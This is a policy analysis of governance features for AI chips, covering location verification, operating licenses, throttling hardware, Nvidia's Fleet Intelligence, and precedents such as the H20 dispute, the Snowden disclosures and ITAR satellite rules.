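People can also trust a check too little. By March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Many officials believed more alarming claims, but the American-led search after the invasion confirmed the agency's finding. Baute, who was defending his own office, blames the agency's failure to publicize its earlier work and the nearly four years without inspections, when governments took worst-case guesses at face value. He also complains that critics kept citing the failures of the 1980s as proof that inspections couldn't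 work. If a chip verifier missed one large diversion, people might likewise disbelieve its later reports, even when they cleared an honest company.

Gloria Z addresses two errors about trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a chip that many attestation schemes rely on. Some security officials treat them as a solution to every problem of trust, while other people dismiss them for AI governance because they have so many known problems.

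False alarms can outnumber correct ones when cheating is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 large computing jobs, of which 100 break a rule, with software that correctly classifies 95% of forbidden jobs and 95% of permitted ones. It flags 95 forbidden jobs and 495 permitted ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. The companies running those 495 jobs have to explain them, perhaps by revealing work they would rather keep private. If the software could also suspend a license, they would lose computing time as well.

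Real error rates may be worse, and for some methods they are unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Monitors can't distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modeling by power use alone.

Too many false alarms also lead to missed cheating. Investigators who find five innocent companies for each guilty one will learn to close cases quickly, which helps smugglers who have a plausible excuse. Officials may instead make the test less strict. In the Malaysian example, raising the cutoff for a reply from 5 milliseconds to 12 would clear more honest chips, but the check could no longer rule out that a chip was in Cambodia.

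### Keeping trust in line with performance

Paid attackers can find flaws before smugglers do. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, an illustrative figure, a team of ten would cost $5 million, or 2% of the price of the 10,000-chip order from Malaysia. The team would need the same physical access as a hostile owner, so chipmakers would have to take responsibility for defending against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD currently don't. If the team failed to break a chip, that would show only that the chip resisted that team for that long.

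Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, reach more people. They can't outbid a large smuggling ring, but a reward of a few million dollars could still attract researchers who would never sell to criminals. The chipmaker also has to pay to fix the flaws they report.

Publishing the check's error rates would address the officials' mistake most directly. To measure them, BIS could move some chips on purpose, without warning the people who run the check, and count how many they notice. In 20 tests, a check that catches 45% of moved chips would find about nine, and would almost never find the 18 that officials expected. At $25,000 each, the chips would tie up $500,000, most of which BIS would get back. Confirming that a check catches 95% rather than 90% would take closer to 200 tests.

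The result depends on the testers' skill. Testers who use a small dealer's methods will measure the 85% rate and miss the ring's 5%. BIS would have to test and publish a separate rate for each kind of attacker, which means hiring people who can do what the ring does. Publishing a low rate also has a drawback, because smugglers learn from it that the check is worth attacking.

A second check helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two checks each missed 55% of diversion independently, together they would miss about 30%, and exports could safely grow 3.3-fold. But if each missed 15% of the dealers' chips and 95% of the ring's, together they would miss 46%, and exports could safely grow only 2.2-fold. A second location check that uses the same private keys would therefore help much less than customs records or surprise visits, although smugglers can stage a data center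 for visitors too.

In Iraq, inspectors compared aerial photographs, seized documents, particle samples and information from other governments. Iraq still did not disclose an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel until 1995, when a senior official's defection forced it to reveal more. Gathering independent evidence also requires staff. Baute describes a team working on Iraq alone that grew from three professionals in 1991 to more than 20 by late 2002.

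Governments could also make looser rules lapse when someone finds a serious flaw in the safeguard that justified them. If BIS had allowed extra exports because of a location check, it would stop approving them until the chipmaker fixed the check. This would hurt honest buyers, since a company might be left with half a cluster and no delivery date for the rest. Suspending operating licenses on chips already delivered would hurt them much more, and it would not affect a smuggling ring whose chips no longer need a license to run.

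A lapse can't bring back chips that smugglers have already taken. In the export example, a flaw that went unnoticed for two years would let 110,000 chips through. The rule also gives chipmakers a reason to hide flaws, because reporting one closes their market. Commerce could reduce that temptation by giving companies time to fix flaws they report and punishing concealment heavily. But smugglers could use a reported flaw during the grace period.

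Raising exports in stages would limit the damage from the start. If officials in the example had first doubled exports, a check that caught 45% would have let through 11,000 chips a year, only a tenth more than before they had any check. They could then have run their tests before deciding on the next increase. Honest buyers would wait longer for their chips, unnecessarily if the check really did catch 90%.

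## What chipmakers stand to lose

A chipmaker has to pay to design, test and support a governance feature, and it may lose customers who don't want a chip that someone else can control. The engineering cost depends mostly on which feature the law requires. The lost sales could be large even if the feature cost nothing to build.

### Circuits, testing and delay

The extra circuits are probably the cheapest part. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents four designs for slowing a chip while it runs. They are meant to restrain a dangerous AI system without shutting down the whole chip, but an operating license also needs a throttle and could use the same circuits.

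They measured the cost in flip-flops, which are small circuits that each store one bit. One throttle closes off part of the cache, the fast memory that the chip's cores share. On an Nvidia A100 it would need

$$16\ \text{cache sections} \times 8\ \text{settings} \times 40\ \text{banks} = 5{,}120\ \text{flip-flops}.$$

One mechanism delays every request to the cache and needs 10,680 flip-flops. Another limits how often the cache can reply and needs 10,400. A third restricts access to the memory inside each core and needs none, because it reuses existing circuits. With a fourth mechanism included, the total is 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors each, that is less than 0.002% of the A100's 54 billion transistors.

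In simulation, closing off seven-eighths of the cache slowed a language model by 80% while it read a prompt, but by only 3% while it wrote an answer. Delaying the cache mainly slowed the writing. A license meant to slow both kinds of work would therefore need at least two of the throttles, which would still add very little to the chip.

These numbers leave out the rest of a license system, such as the meter, and Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the hardware. But even the thousands of security blocks that Ansari describes would take up less than 1% of an H100.

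Less information is available about the other engineering costs. O'Gara and colleagues say that research and testing will inevitably raise the price of a chip, though plausibly not by a large percentage, because leading chips are already expensive. They give no dollar figure and treat the slowdown from metering as an open research question.

A governance feature could cost a chipmaker much more by delaying a new chip than by adding circuits to it. As an invented example, suppose a company sells two million chips a year at $25,000 each, and the feature makes each chip 1% larger. The company gets about 1% fewer chips from each silicon wafer, which costs it at most $500 million a year in sales. If the feature also delays the new model by three months, the company has to sell 500,000 of the old model instead. If each of those brings in $5,000 less, it loses $2.5 billion, which is five times the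 maximum yearly cost of the larger chip.

A chipmaker can avoid most of that loss if it knows about the requirement before it finishes designing a generation of chips. A law's deadline may therefore matter more to the company than the size of the circuits.

### A software check and a redesigned chip

A location check in software avoids nearly all of these costs. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites Nvidia's statement that such software is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia already gives away its Fleet Intelligence software.

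| Cost | Location check in software | Redesigned chip with an operating license |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | None | Probably under 1% |
| Time to build | Short, if the chip already has a secure identity | 18 months to four years, by CNAS's estimate |
| Servers | Must be near the chips | Can be anywhere, because distance doesn't matter |
| Wrong result | Someone has to investigate | The chip slows down or stops |
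| Published cost | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years, by IAPS's estimate | O'Gara and colleagues give no figure |

The software check costs more if the law requires a precise location. CAIS Action Fund says the check can place a chip within about 50 miles. For one server to prove that, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply would have to arrive in just over half a millisecond, so the chipmaker would need a server in or near almost every city with a large data center. Checking only that a chip in Kuala Lumpur isn't in China allows a reply time of up to 12 milliseconds, so one server could cover a much larger area.

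Some data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security. According to CAIS Action Fund, the bill allows on-site audits or inventories for these, which replace the engineering cost with a labor cost.

A false alarm is a much bigger problem for a license than for a location check. If each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster has a 0.01% chance per day of wrongly rejecting a valid license, one chip stops every day on average. Large training runs usually depend on all their chips working together, so one failure can interrupt the whole job. If restarting takes half an hour and computing time is worth $2 per chip-hour, each failure costs $10,000. That adds up to about $3.7 million a year, or 1.5% of the cluster's $250 million price.

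The customer bears this loss first, but would probably demand compensation or a lower price. O'Gara and colleagues warn that sealed enclosures could keep technicians from repairing failed hardware. A chipmaker might then also have to pay to replace a whole unit when one part breaks.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group for American chip companies, opposes the Chip Security Act. In a statement by its president, John Neuffer, SIA (2026) rejects blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and says that rushing to require costly features would weaken global trust in American chips and hurt exports. SIA says its members oppose chip diversion, and it offers to work with Congress on other approaches.

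The complaint about cost is much stronger against redesigned chips than against a software location check. It is fair to say that neither has been tested against determined smugglers. CAIS Action Fund objects that trade associations have set an impossible condition by asking for proof at global scale before anyone requires global deployment. A staged requirement, starting with one region or one generation of chips, would solve this problem.

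Chipmakers could lose foreign customers' trust even if the engineering works. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade group, writes in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that foreign customers already worry about American technology. He argues that a tracking mandate would make the US government seem to be increasing its control over that technology. Chinese companies would then advertise their products as "tracking-free", he writes, and some buyers would switch.

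Flynn calls the existing worries unfounded and accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but he objects to the government requiring it. He is also concerned that a later version of the bill mentions "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run on their chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks reveal nothing about what a chip is running, and that the chipmaker would contact the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

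Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that law-abiding companies would pay for location tracking and deal with its false alarms, while sophisticated smugglers would keep smuggling chips. If so, American chipmakers could lose honest customers without much reduction in smuggling.

Opponents can point to commercial satellites, which Congress put under the export rules for weapons, known as ITAR, in 1998. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, recalls in Townhall that foreign manufacturers responded by selling "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. This is good evidence that rivals will turn an American restriction into a selling point. But satellite buyers were avoiding export paperwork and the risk of a refused license, which AI chip buyers already face without any governance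 feature. A location check that led to faster approvals would reduce that burden.

### What happened to the H20

China's treatment of Nvidia's H20 is the case closest to the industry's prediction. Nvidia introduced the chip in late 2023 to comply with US export limits. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, puts its performance at 15 to 30% of the H100's, yet the H20 accounted for 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. Washington restricted sales of the chip in April 2025, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the US government said it would allow sales again.

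Chinese companies seemed eager to buy Nvidia's H20 chips. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 of them from TSMC because its stock could not meet demand.

That same week, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and submit documents. Its statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), identified no specific flaw. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by unnamed American experts. In TRT World's version, the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have mature tracking and remote shutdown technology. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), they said that Nvidia's technologies for these purposes are mature, which could mean merely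 that the company knows how to build them.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors. Within a week it published a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The post appeared in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had to reassure Chinese officials that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches while persuading American officials not to require them.

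Reber argued that any built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, as researchers found with the Clipper chip. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But Nvidia accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone's remote-wipe function. CAIS Action Fund quotes this passage in defense of location checks but leaves out the word "optional". A legally required check is not optional, even if the owner installs the software. For the same reason, Nvidia's own requirement that foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence is hard to reconcile with the passage.

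By August 12, despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The warnings were strongest for government and national security work. Later that month, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had told China very clearly that the chip had no backdoor.

Beijing then also resisted a better chip, the H200. Washington had agreed to allow its sale, and Nvidia expected more than a million orders from China. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials stopped the shipments, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Financial Times. Officials also told technology companies, without giving a reason, to avoid the chips unless strictly necessary.

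By May, Beijing had blocked the H20 and the H200 and added an Nvidia gaming chip to its list of banned imports. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* says the government wanted to support Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei while they caught up. President Trump similarly said that China blocked the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

The security concern may still have been real. Beijing gave its strongest warnings about government work, where a backdoor would do the most damage. But a government promoting its own industry might also start with the purchases it controls most easily. The bans on later chips, including a gaming chip, suggest that industrial policy became at least as important as security.

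Many Chinese buyers apparently still wanted Nvidia's chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents covering $3.2 billion in projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the projects were at universities and government-backed companies. The total includes plans as well as completed purchases, so it doesn't show how many chips arrived.

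A chipmaker loses the sale if either the customer or the customer's government objects. Nvidia sold just over $17 billion of products in China in its 2025 fiscal year, or about $4.3 billion a quarter. Eastland reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. Nobody can say how much of the decline came from fear of backdoors, because US export limits and China's support for its own industry were also reducing sales.

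The H20 had no known tracking feature, so the episode shows that a proposal alone can give a foreign regulator grounds for suspicion, but not how much a real feature would cost chipmakers. It is also weak evidence of how buyers in Malaysia, the Gulf or Europe would react, since their governments have less reason to exclude American chips. A location check is meant to protect sales to those buyers.

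### Foreign sales after Snowden

Edward Snowden's 2013 leak is a comparable case involving a wider range of customers. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, released documents showing that the agency collected data from American internet companies, which gave foreign customers a specific reason to distrust American technology.

In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud companies would lose about $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. He used a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had canceled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. For the lower figure, he assumed that American companies would eventually lose about 10% of the foreign market, and for the higher figure, 20%.

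These figures come from a forecast and a survey, though people still cite them as measures of lost sales. Castro made the forecast only two months after the first disclosures. The survey came when the news was fresh, and respondents could say they were less likely to buy without having to act on it. American companies went on to lead the European cloud market, though the disclosures may still have slowed their growth.

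Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reported that its orders fell 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia in the quarter ending in October 2013. The company acknowledged that the surveillance disclosures had made some customers hesitate. But its orders also fell 18% in India and Mexico, and emerging economies were weak that year, so the disclosures can explain only part of the decline.

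A disclosed location check should cause less alarm than secret access to people's data. Workload reporting is closer to what Snowden revealed, and an operating license might worry a buyer more, because it could stop the work. So the Snowden evidence supports the industry's fear mainly for features that go beyond checking location.

### Whether customers have somewhere else to go

If one American chipmaker voluntarily adds a governance feature, its customers can buy from an American competitor that doesn't. A law requiring all American chipmakers to add the feature would remove this disadvantage, so Nvidia would not lose sales to AMD merely for complying. Both companies could still lose sales to Chinese suppliers, which US law can't require to add the feature.

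A buyer who distrusts Washington may not trust Beijing either. A Chinese company can advertise a chip as free of tracking, but a customer in Malaysia would find that claim as hard to check as Nvidia's. CAIS Action Fund also says China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand, though Huawei's shipments are growing.

The American chips cost $250 million. Suppose the Malaysian company could buy the same computing power from a Chinese supplier for $325 million, including extra electricity and the cost of rewriting its software. The company will accept the governance feature unless avoiding it is worth more than the $75 million difference. A game studio would almost certainly accept a location check rather than pay that much, but a defense ministry might pay it to avoid an off-switch that another government controls.

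If the Chinese supplier's price fell to $275 million, buyers who valued avoiding the feature at more than $25 million would switch, so American companies would lose more customers. These companies can require more of their customers while their chips are much better, but a long-lasting rule has to keep working after that lead shrinks.

Supporters also expect a governance feature to bring in new sales. Six companies told congressional leaders that the Chip Security Act would lead to "faster export approvals" and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Suppose American chipmakers sell $20 billion of chips a year to countries where exports require licenses, and distrust costs them 4% of that, or $800 million. Four more orders the size of the Malaysian one would more than offset the loss. But BIS would have to approve those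 orders, and so far no governance feature has clearly led to better terms for exporters.

A check that works would also end some sales to smugglers' front companies. CAIS Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 each, which look like black-market prices. At $25,000 per chip, the original sales would have been worth about $3.5 billion. A chipmaker with a waiting list could sell the same chips to honest customers, but one with unsold stock would lose the revenue. The export controls are meant to end those sales, so this loss is no reason to reject the check.

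Chipmakers could also use the features for their own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. A feature that detected or limited this could push those customers toward the more expensive data-center chips. The extra revenue would help pay for the engineering, but the feature would also give customers another reason to look for a supplier that leaves it out.

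## What customers gain in security, and what they risk

Chipmakers might lose fewer sales over a governance feature if it also protected their customers. CNAS points out that leading AI developers already want better physical security and confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of a machine while a processor works on it. The developers want to protect their models, but much of the same research would make governance features harder to defeat.

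### Shared parts and the final key

Signed firmware protects a cloud company by preventing someone who rents a server for a day from leaving altered firmware behind to spy on the next customer. The same signature check stops the chip's owner from removing a meter or a license check.

Confidential computing keeps data and model weights encrypted outside a protected area of the processor. An AI company that rents chips can use it to hide its weights from the cloud company's staff, or from a thief who copies the machine's memory. Chip identity helps buyers detect counterfeits, which can't produce a signature that traces back to the maker. If an owner reports a theft, the maker can recognize the stolen chip the next time it sends its signature.

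These security features protect the chip's owner from outsiders. Governance can use the same parts to enforce rules on the owner. The difference is who decides what the chip accepts or reports when the owner and someone else disagree.

CNAS praises Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, for putting customers' security and privacy first. The module lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, which helps deter theft. It also helps block apps that Apple hasn't authorized, so the same module that protects owners from thieves limits what they can do with their phones. Many video games similarly use a security module in the player's own computer to prevent the player from cheating.

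| Feature | Use to the owner | Use to the rule-maker | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Blocks malicious firmware | Stops the owner removing a check | Both |
| Chip identity and attestation | Exposes counterfeit or altered chips | Shows which chip is replying | Both |
| Encrypted memory | Protects weights and data from theft | Can stop the owner altering a measurement | Both, but mainly the owner |
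| Fleet monitoring | Finds faults and idle chips | Shows how heavily chips are used | Both |
| Forced updates | Close known flaws quickly | Keep the rules on the chip current | Both, but the owner can't refuse |
| Location check | Can help trace stolen chips | Reveals diversion | Mainly the rule-maker |
| Operating license from an outside issuer | None | Stops unauthorized use | Only the rule-maker |
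| Cap on cluster size | None | Prevents large training runs | Only the rule-maker |

Whether a feature protects customers or puts them at risk can depend on who holds the keys. If the owner issued the operating licenses, stolen chips would soon stop working, much like a phone that its owner has wiped remotely. A government's licensing scheme would use the same circuits.

The hardware features that serve both security and governance can also make rules harder to enforce. Encryption that protects a company's work from thieves also hides it from inspectors, unless the company agrees to reveal something about it.

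### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main deployed case, covering more than 100,000 GPUs by Nvidia's count. The company announced it as an optional monitoring service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. By default, the agent sends data every minute to a service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard.

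NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. Some of it identifies the machine, such as each GPU's serial number, its firmware version and the server's public internet address. Other readings reveal faults, including high temperatures, memory errors and failing links between chips. The agent also records how heavily the chips are used, including the share of time that a GPU is using its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

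Customers mainly get early warning of faults. NVIDIA developed the service with feedback from two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, and its launch post quotes Lambda's chief scientific officer saying that the alerts catch both active failures and early signs of trouble. The benefit is plausible, though NVIDIA chose the testimonial. If an interruption to a 10,000-chip training run costs $10,000, as in the earlier example, catching one failing chip a week in time would save about $520,000 a year. The software should use less than 1% of a server's processor.

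On the two newest generations of chips, the service also uses remote attestation to check the firmware once a day. This can alert an owner to tampering by a hacker, but it doesn't protect the owner against Nvidia, which supplies the signing key and the expected measurement and decides whether the chip passes.

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits Fleet Intelligence's integrity check to machines that are not running in confidential computing mode. In this product, at least, a customer that turns the mode on to protect its model weights can't yet use the check on the same machine, although supporters present the two features as a package.

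### How it infers location

An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company's location verification software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carries a Reuters report, describes the expected accuracy as about the same as that of other internet-based services. That should usually be enough to identify a country.

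The agent's list of collected data includes neither delay nor coordinates. Nvidia may still use the delay method, because its servers could time the replies themselves. The list does include the public internet address, which usually indicates a country but is much easier to fake than a short delay. The agent can send its data through a proxy, an intermediate server that might be somewhere else, so an observer might see the proxy's address instead. A proxy can't defeat a delay test in the same way, because it only slows the reply.

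The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the customer assigns each machine to a zone. The zone therefore shows where the customer says the machine is, and an auditor would still have to check that.

It isn't entirely clear who sees the results. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* describes a tool that lets customers verify the location of their own products for an audit by BIS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Yet the agent sends internet addresses to a service that Nvidia hosts. A customer that wants to keep its locations from Nvidia would have to trust how the company handles the data, or not send it.

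### What stays under the customer's control

The customer can decline to send data. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives a single command that deletes the agent's credentials and ends its reports to Nvidia. It also describes an offline mode, which saves the readings to files on the customer's machine. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide explains how to turn off the integrity check or leave usage figures out of the reports. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change this period.

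Nvidia has also published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The company describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can report on a GPU but can't change the GPU's settings or shut it down.

These terms suit a customer worried about Nvidia, but they make the software weak against smuggling. A smuggler can turn it off or alter the published code to send false readings. Only the signed integrity check is hard to forge, and in Fleet Intelligence the H100 doesn't have it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it.

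Foreign neoclouds no longer have that choice under Nvidia's new requirement. The off command can still work on their machines, but using it would break Nvidia's terms. Nvidia turned a customer's security tool into a governance feature by taking away the customer's right to refuse it, without altering the chips. The method depends on someone noticing when a machine stops reporting and following up.

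### A new way in for attackers

Security engineers often object that any access for a third party is also a way in for attackers. Each added program, set of credentials or outside server is another place where something can go wrong, and the customer's own precautions can't protect the outside server.

Fleet Intelligence has some of these weak points, though most are ordinary ones. Installing the agent requires administrator rights, so an attacker who added malicious code to an official version could take over the servers of anyone who installed it. The agent also stores credentials on each machine. By default, only an administrator on that machine can query the agent. The customer can open it to the network so that other monitoring tools can read the data, but the agent then sends its replies unencrypted.

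The data Nvidia collects through Fleet Intelligence may be the more attractive target. It includes the firmware and driver versions on each customer's machines. An attacker who stole it could find out which companies were running versions with known flaws, how many chips each company had, and how busy those chips were. Customers who accept Fleet Intelligence for location checks disclose all of this, although a location check alone would need essentially only a chip's identity and the time its reply took.

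### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Opponents of built-in access often cite the 2024 intrusions into American telephone companies by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have had access for months to systems the companies used to handle wiretap requests.

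The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this in a joint statement that November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

The agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems. Cisco, whose network equipment was among the targets, reported in February 2025 that the hackers had used legitimate login details to access its devices in all but one of the cases it had investigated. So the public evidence shows that hackers obtained information connected with lawful surveillance, but not that the legal requirement to support wiretaps caused the break-in. The companies would have held call records even without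 that requirement.

The case still supports a narrower warning about chips, that records made for investigators are also useful to the people under investigation. If smugglers broke into a chip verifier and found its list of suspicious chips, they would know which of their front companies BIS had noticed and which were still safe to use.

### Read-only checks and remote shutdown

Supporters reply that the damage from a break-in depends on what the system can do. An intruder who breaks into a wiretap system can get private conversations. A location-check system stores rough distances, and an intruder who took it over could make legitimate chips appear missing or smuggled chips appear to be in place. That could delay a company's next order or help a smuggler, but every chip would keep running.

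An intruder who took over a system that could shut chips down would do much more harm. If the system covered 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence covers, and computing time was worth $2 per chip-hour, stopping them all would cost their users $4.8 million a day. If it covered the roughly 18 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to late 2025, the loss would be about $860 million a day, not counting losses to hospitals, banks or anyone else who depended on the work. A state preparing for war might try very hard to get that power, but it would gain much less from a list of distances.

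The reply is convincing for a simple location check, as long as no later update adds the power to change or stop a chip.

A check that sends no commands can also stop work if a customer makes other systems depend on it. Intel offers a service that checks its own processors and Nvidia's GPUs together. The service relies on Nvidia's attestation service to check the GPUs and returns an error if that service is unavailable. A company that releases its model weights only to machines that pass the combined check couldn't load them onto new machines during an outage. An attacker who disabled Nvidia's service could therefore disrupt the company's work, even though the company chose this arrangement for its own security.

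### Whether customers would pay

The best evidence of demand would be customers paying for these features where no rule requires them. Fleet Intelligence is free, so its use is little evidence of that. Its 100,000 GPUs equal only about 2.5% of the roughly 4 million data-center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, though the service became generally available only six months ago and may well grow.

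Some of those customers may have wanted better access to chips rather than security. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped its customers in Asia get approved for GPUs. This commercial benefit is real, but it would disappear if the export rule did.

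A customer that pays for one feature also doesn't necessarily want the others. An AI company that pays extra for encrypted memory wants to keep its weights secret, but that doesn't show it wants an operating license. Lambda praised the fault alerts, which a monitoring tool could provide without checking location.

Nvidia could learn more about demand for location checks by selling them separately in the United States, where its new requirement doesn't apply. Cloud companies might buy the checks if their own customers wanted proof of which country was processing their data, or if insurers offered a discount on theft coverage. Without charging, Nvidia could still publish how many American customers leave the daily integrity check on when they can turn it off.

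## Whether controls speed up rival chip industries

A buyer who refuses an American chip because of its governance feature has to get computing power from someone else. If enough buyers turn to foreign chipmakers, those companies will have more money to expand, and more of the world's AI chips will lack the feature.

The testable claim is that governance features will cause other countries to make more AI chips than they otherwise would. Growth in Chinese production does not by itself prove this, because China had reasons to build its own chips before anyone proposed these features.

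The claim that governance features would speed up rival chip industries depends on three premises. The incentive to build rival chips must not already be at its maximum, and the features must add to it. Foreign producers must be able to expand when demand rises. Buyers outside the United States and China must also be willing to switch, or the effect will be limited to China.

The effect on coverage would be small at first. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If all of Nvidia's output had a working governance feature and none of Huawei's did, about 96% of their combined output would be governed. Doubling Huawei's output would lower that share only to about 93%. But most of the ungoverned chips would be in China, where coverage would matter most for verifying a US–China agreement.

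### How satellites became "ITAR-free"

Critics point to what happened when the United States treated commercial satellites as weapons. It did so for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when it moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how the government came to reverse that change. Soon after the 1996 move, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before anyone insured more launches, and American satellite companies allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the cause. No US officials took part in the review.

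Members of Congress feared that the advice had also helped China's missile program. In 1998 Congress moved satellites back under ITAR, the weapons export rules, effective March 1999. By December 2000, some of the strongest supporters of the change were conceding that Congress might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

The rule gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid even minor American parts. Under ITAR, a European company that put one controlled American component in a satellite needed the US government's permission to re-export the whole satellite. Under the Commerce rules, it usually needed no permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of the satellite's value. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that uncertainty over licenses had encouraged other countries to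 develop satellites without American suppliers. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2005.

American companies lost market share over the same years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) reports that the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review reports a larger fall, from an average of 83% before the change to 50% afterwards, and says export rules were a significant cause but not the only one.

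Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. Based on its surveys, the Commerce Department estimated that they averaged $588 million a year in 2003–2006 and totaled $988 million to $2 billion in 2009–2012. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated the cost to satellite manufacturers at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is around $2 billion a year, more than three times the Commerce Department's figure for 2003–2006.

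The surveys asked American companies and universities how much business they had lost because of the rules. Many respondents wanted lighter rules, so their answers are better evidence of how customers behaved than of how much money the respondents lost. In the 2014 assessment, 128 organizations said export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One supplier said customers in allied countries would do everything possible to avoid ITAR and treated the company as the "supplier of last choice".

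### How much the satellite rule caused

Hoffner thinks the usual account blames the rule for too much. The US share was already recovering by 2009, and in 2013 it reached 69%, higher than before 1999, although satellites were still under ITAR. Two years earlier, William Reinsch, who led a trade association, had described the business as "market share that is permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough For U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

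Timing also weakens the comparison with the 1990s. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, often three or more years after it was ordered, so many satellites counted in 1996–1998 were ordered while ITAR still applied. The fall in market share also followed the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

The "ITAR-free" products did not last either. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its line by 2013. The State Department found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along, because several suppliers had neglected to get licenses.

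The recovery under ITAR is strong evidence that the rule did not permanently push American companies out of the market for whole satellites. It is weaker evidence about parts, because American suppliers were still reporting in 2012 and 2013 that European customers had redesigned their products to avoid American components. A French company that has found a French supplier may have little reason to switch back.

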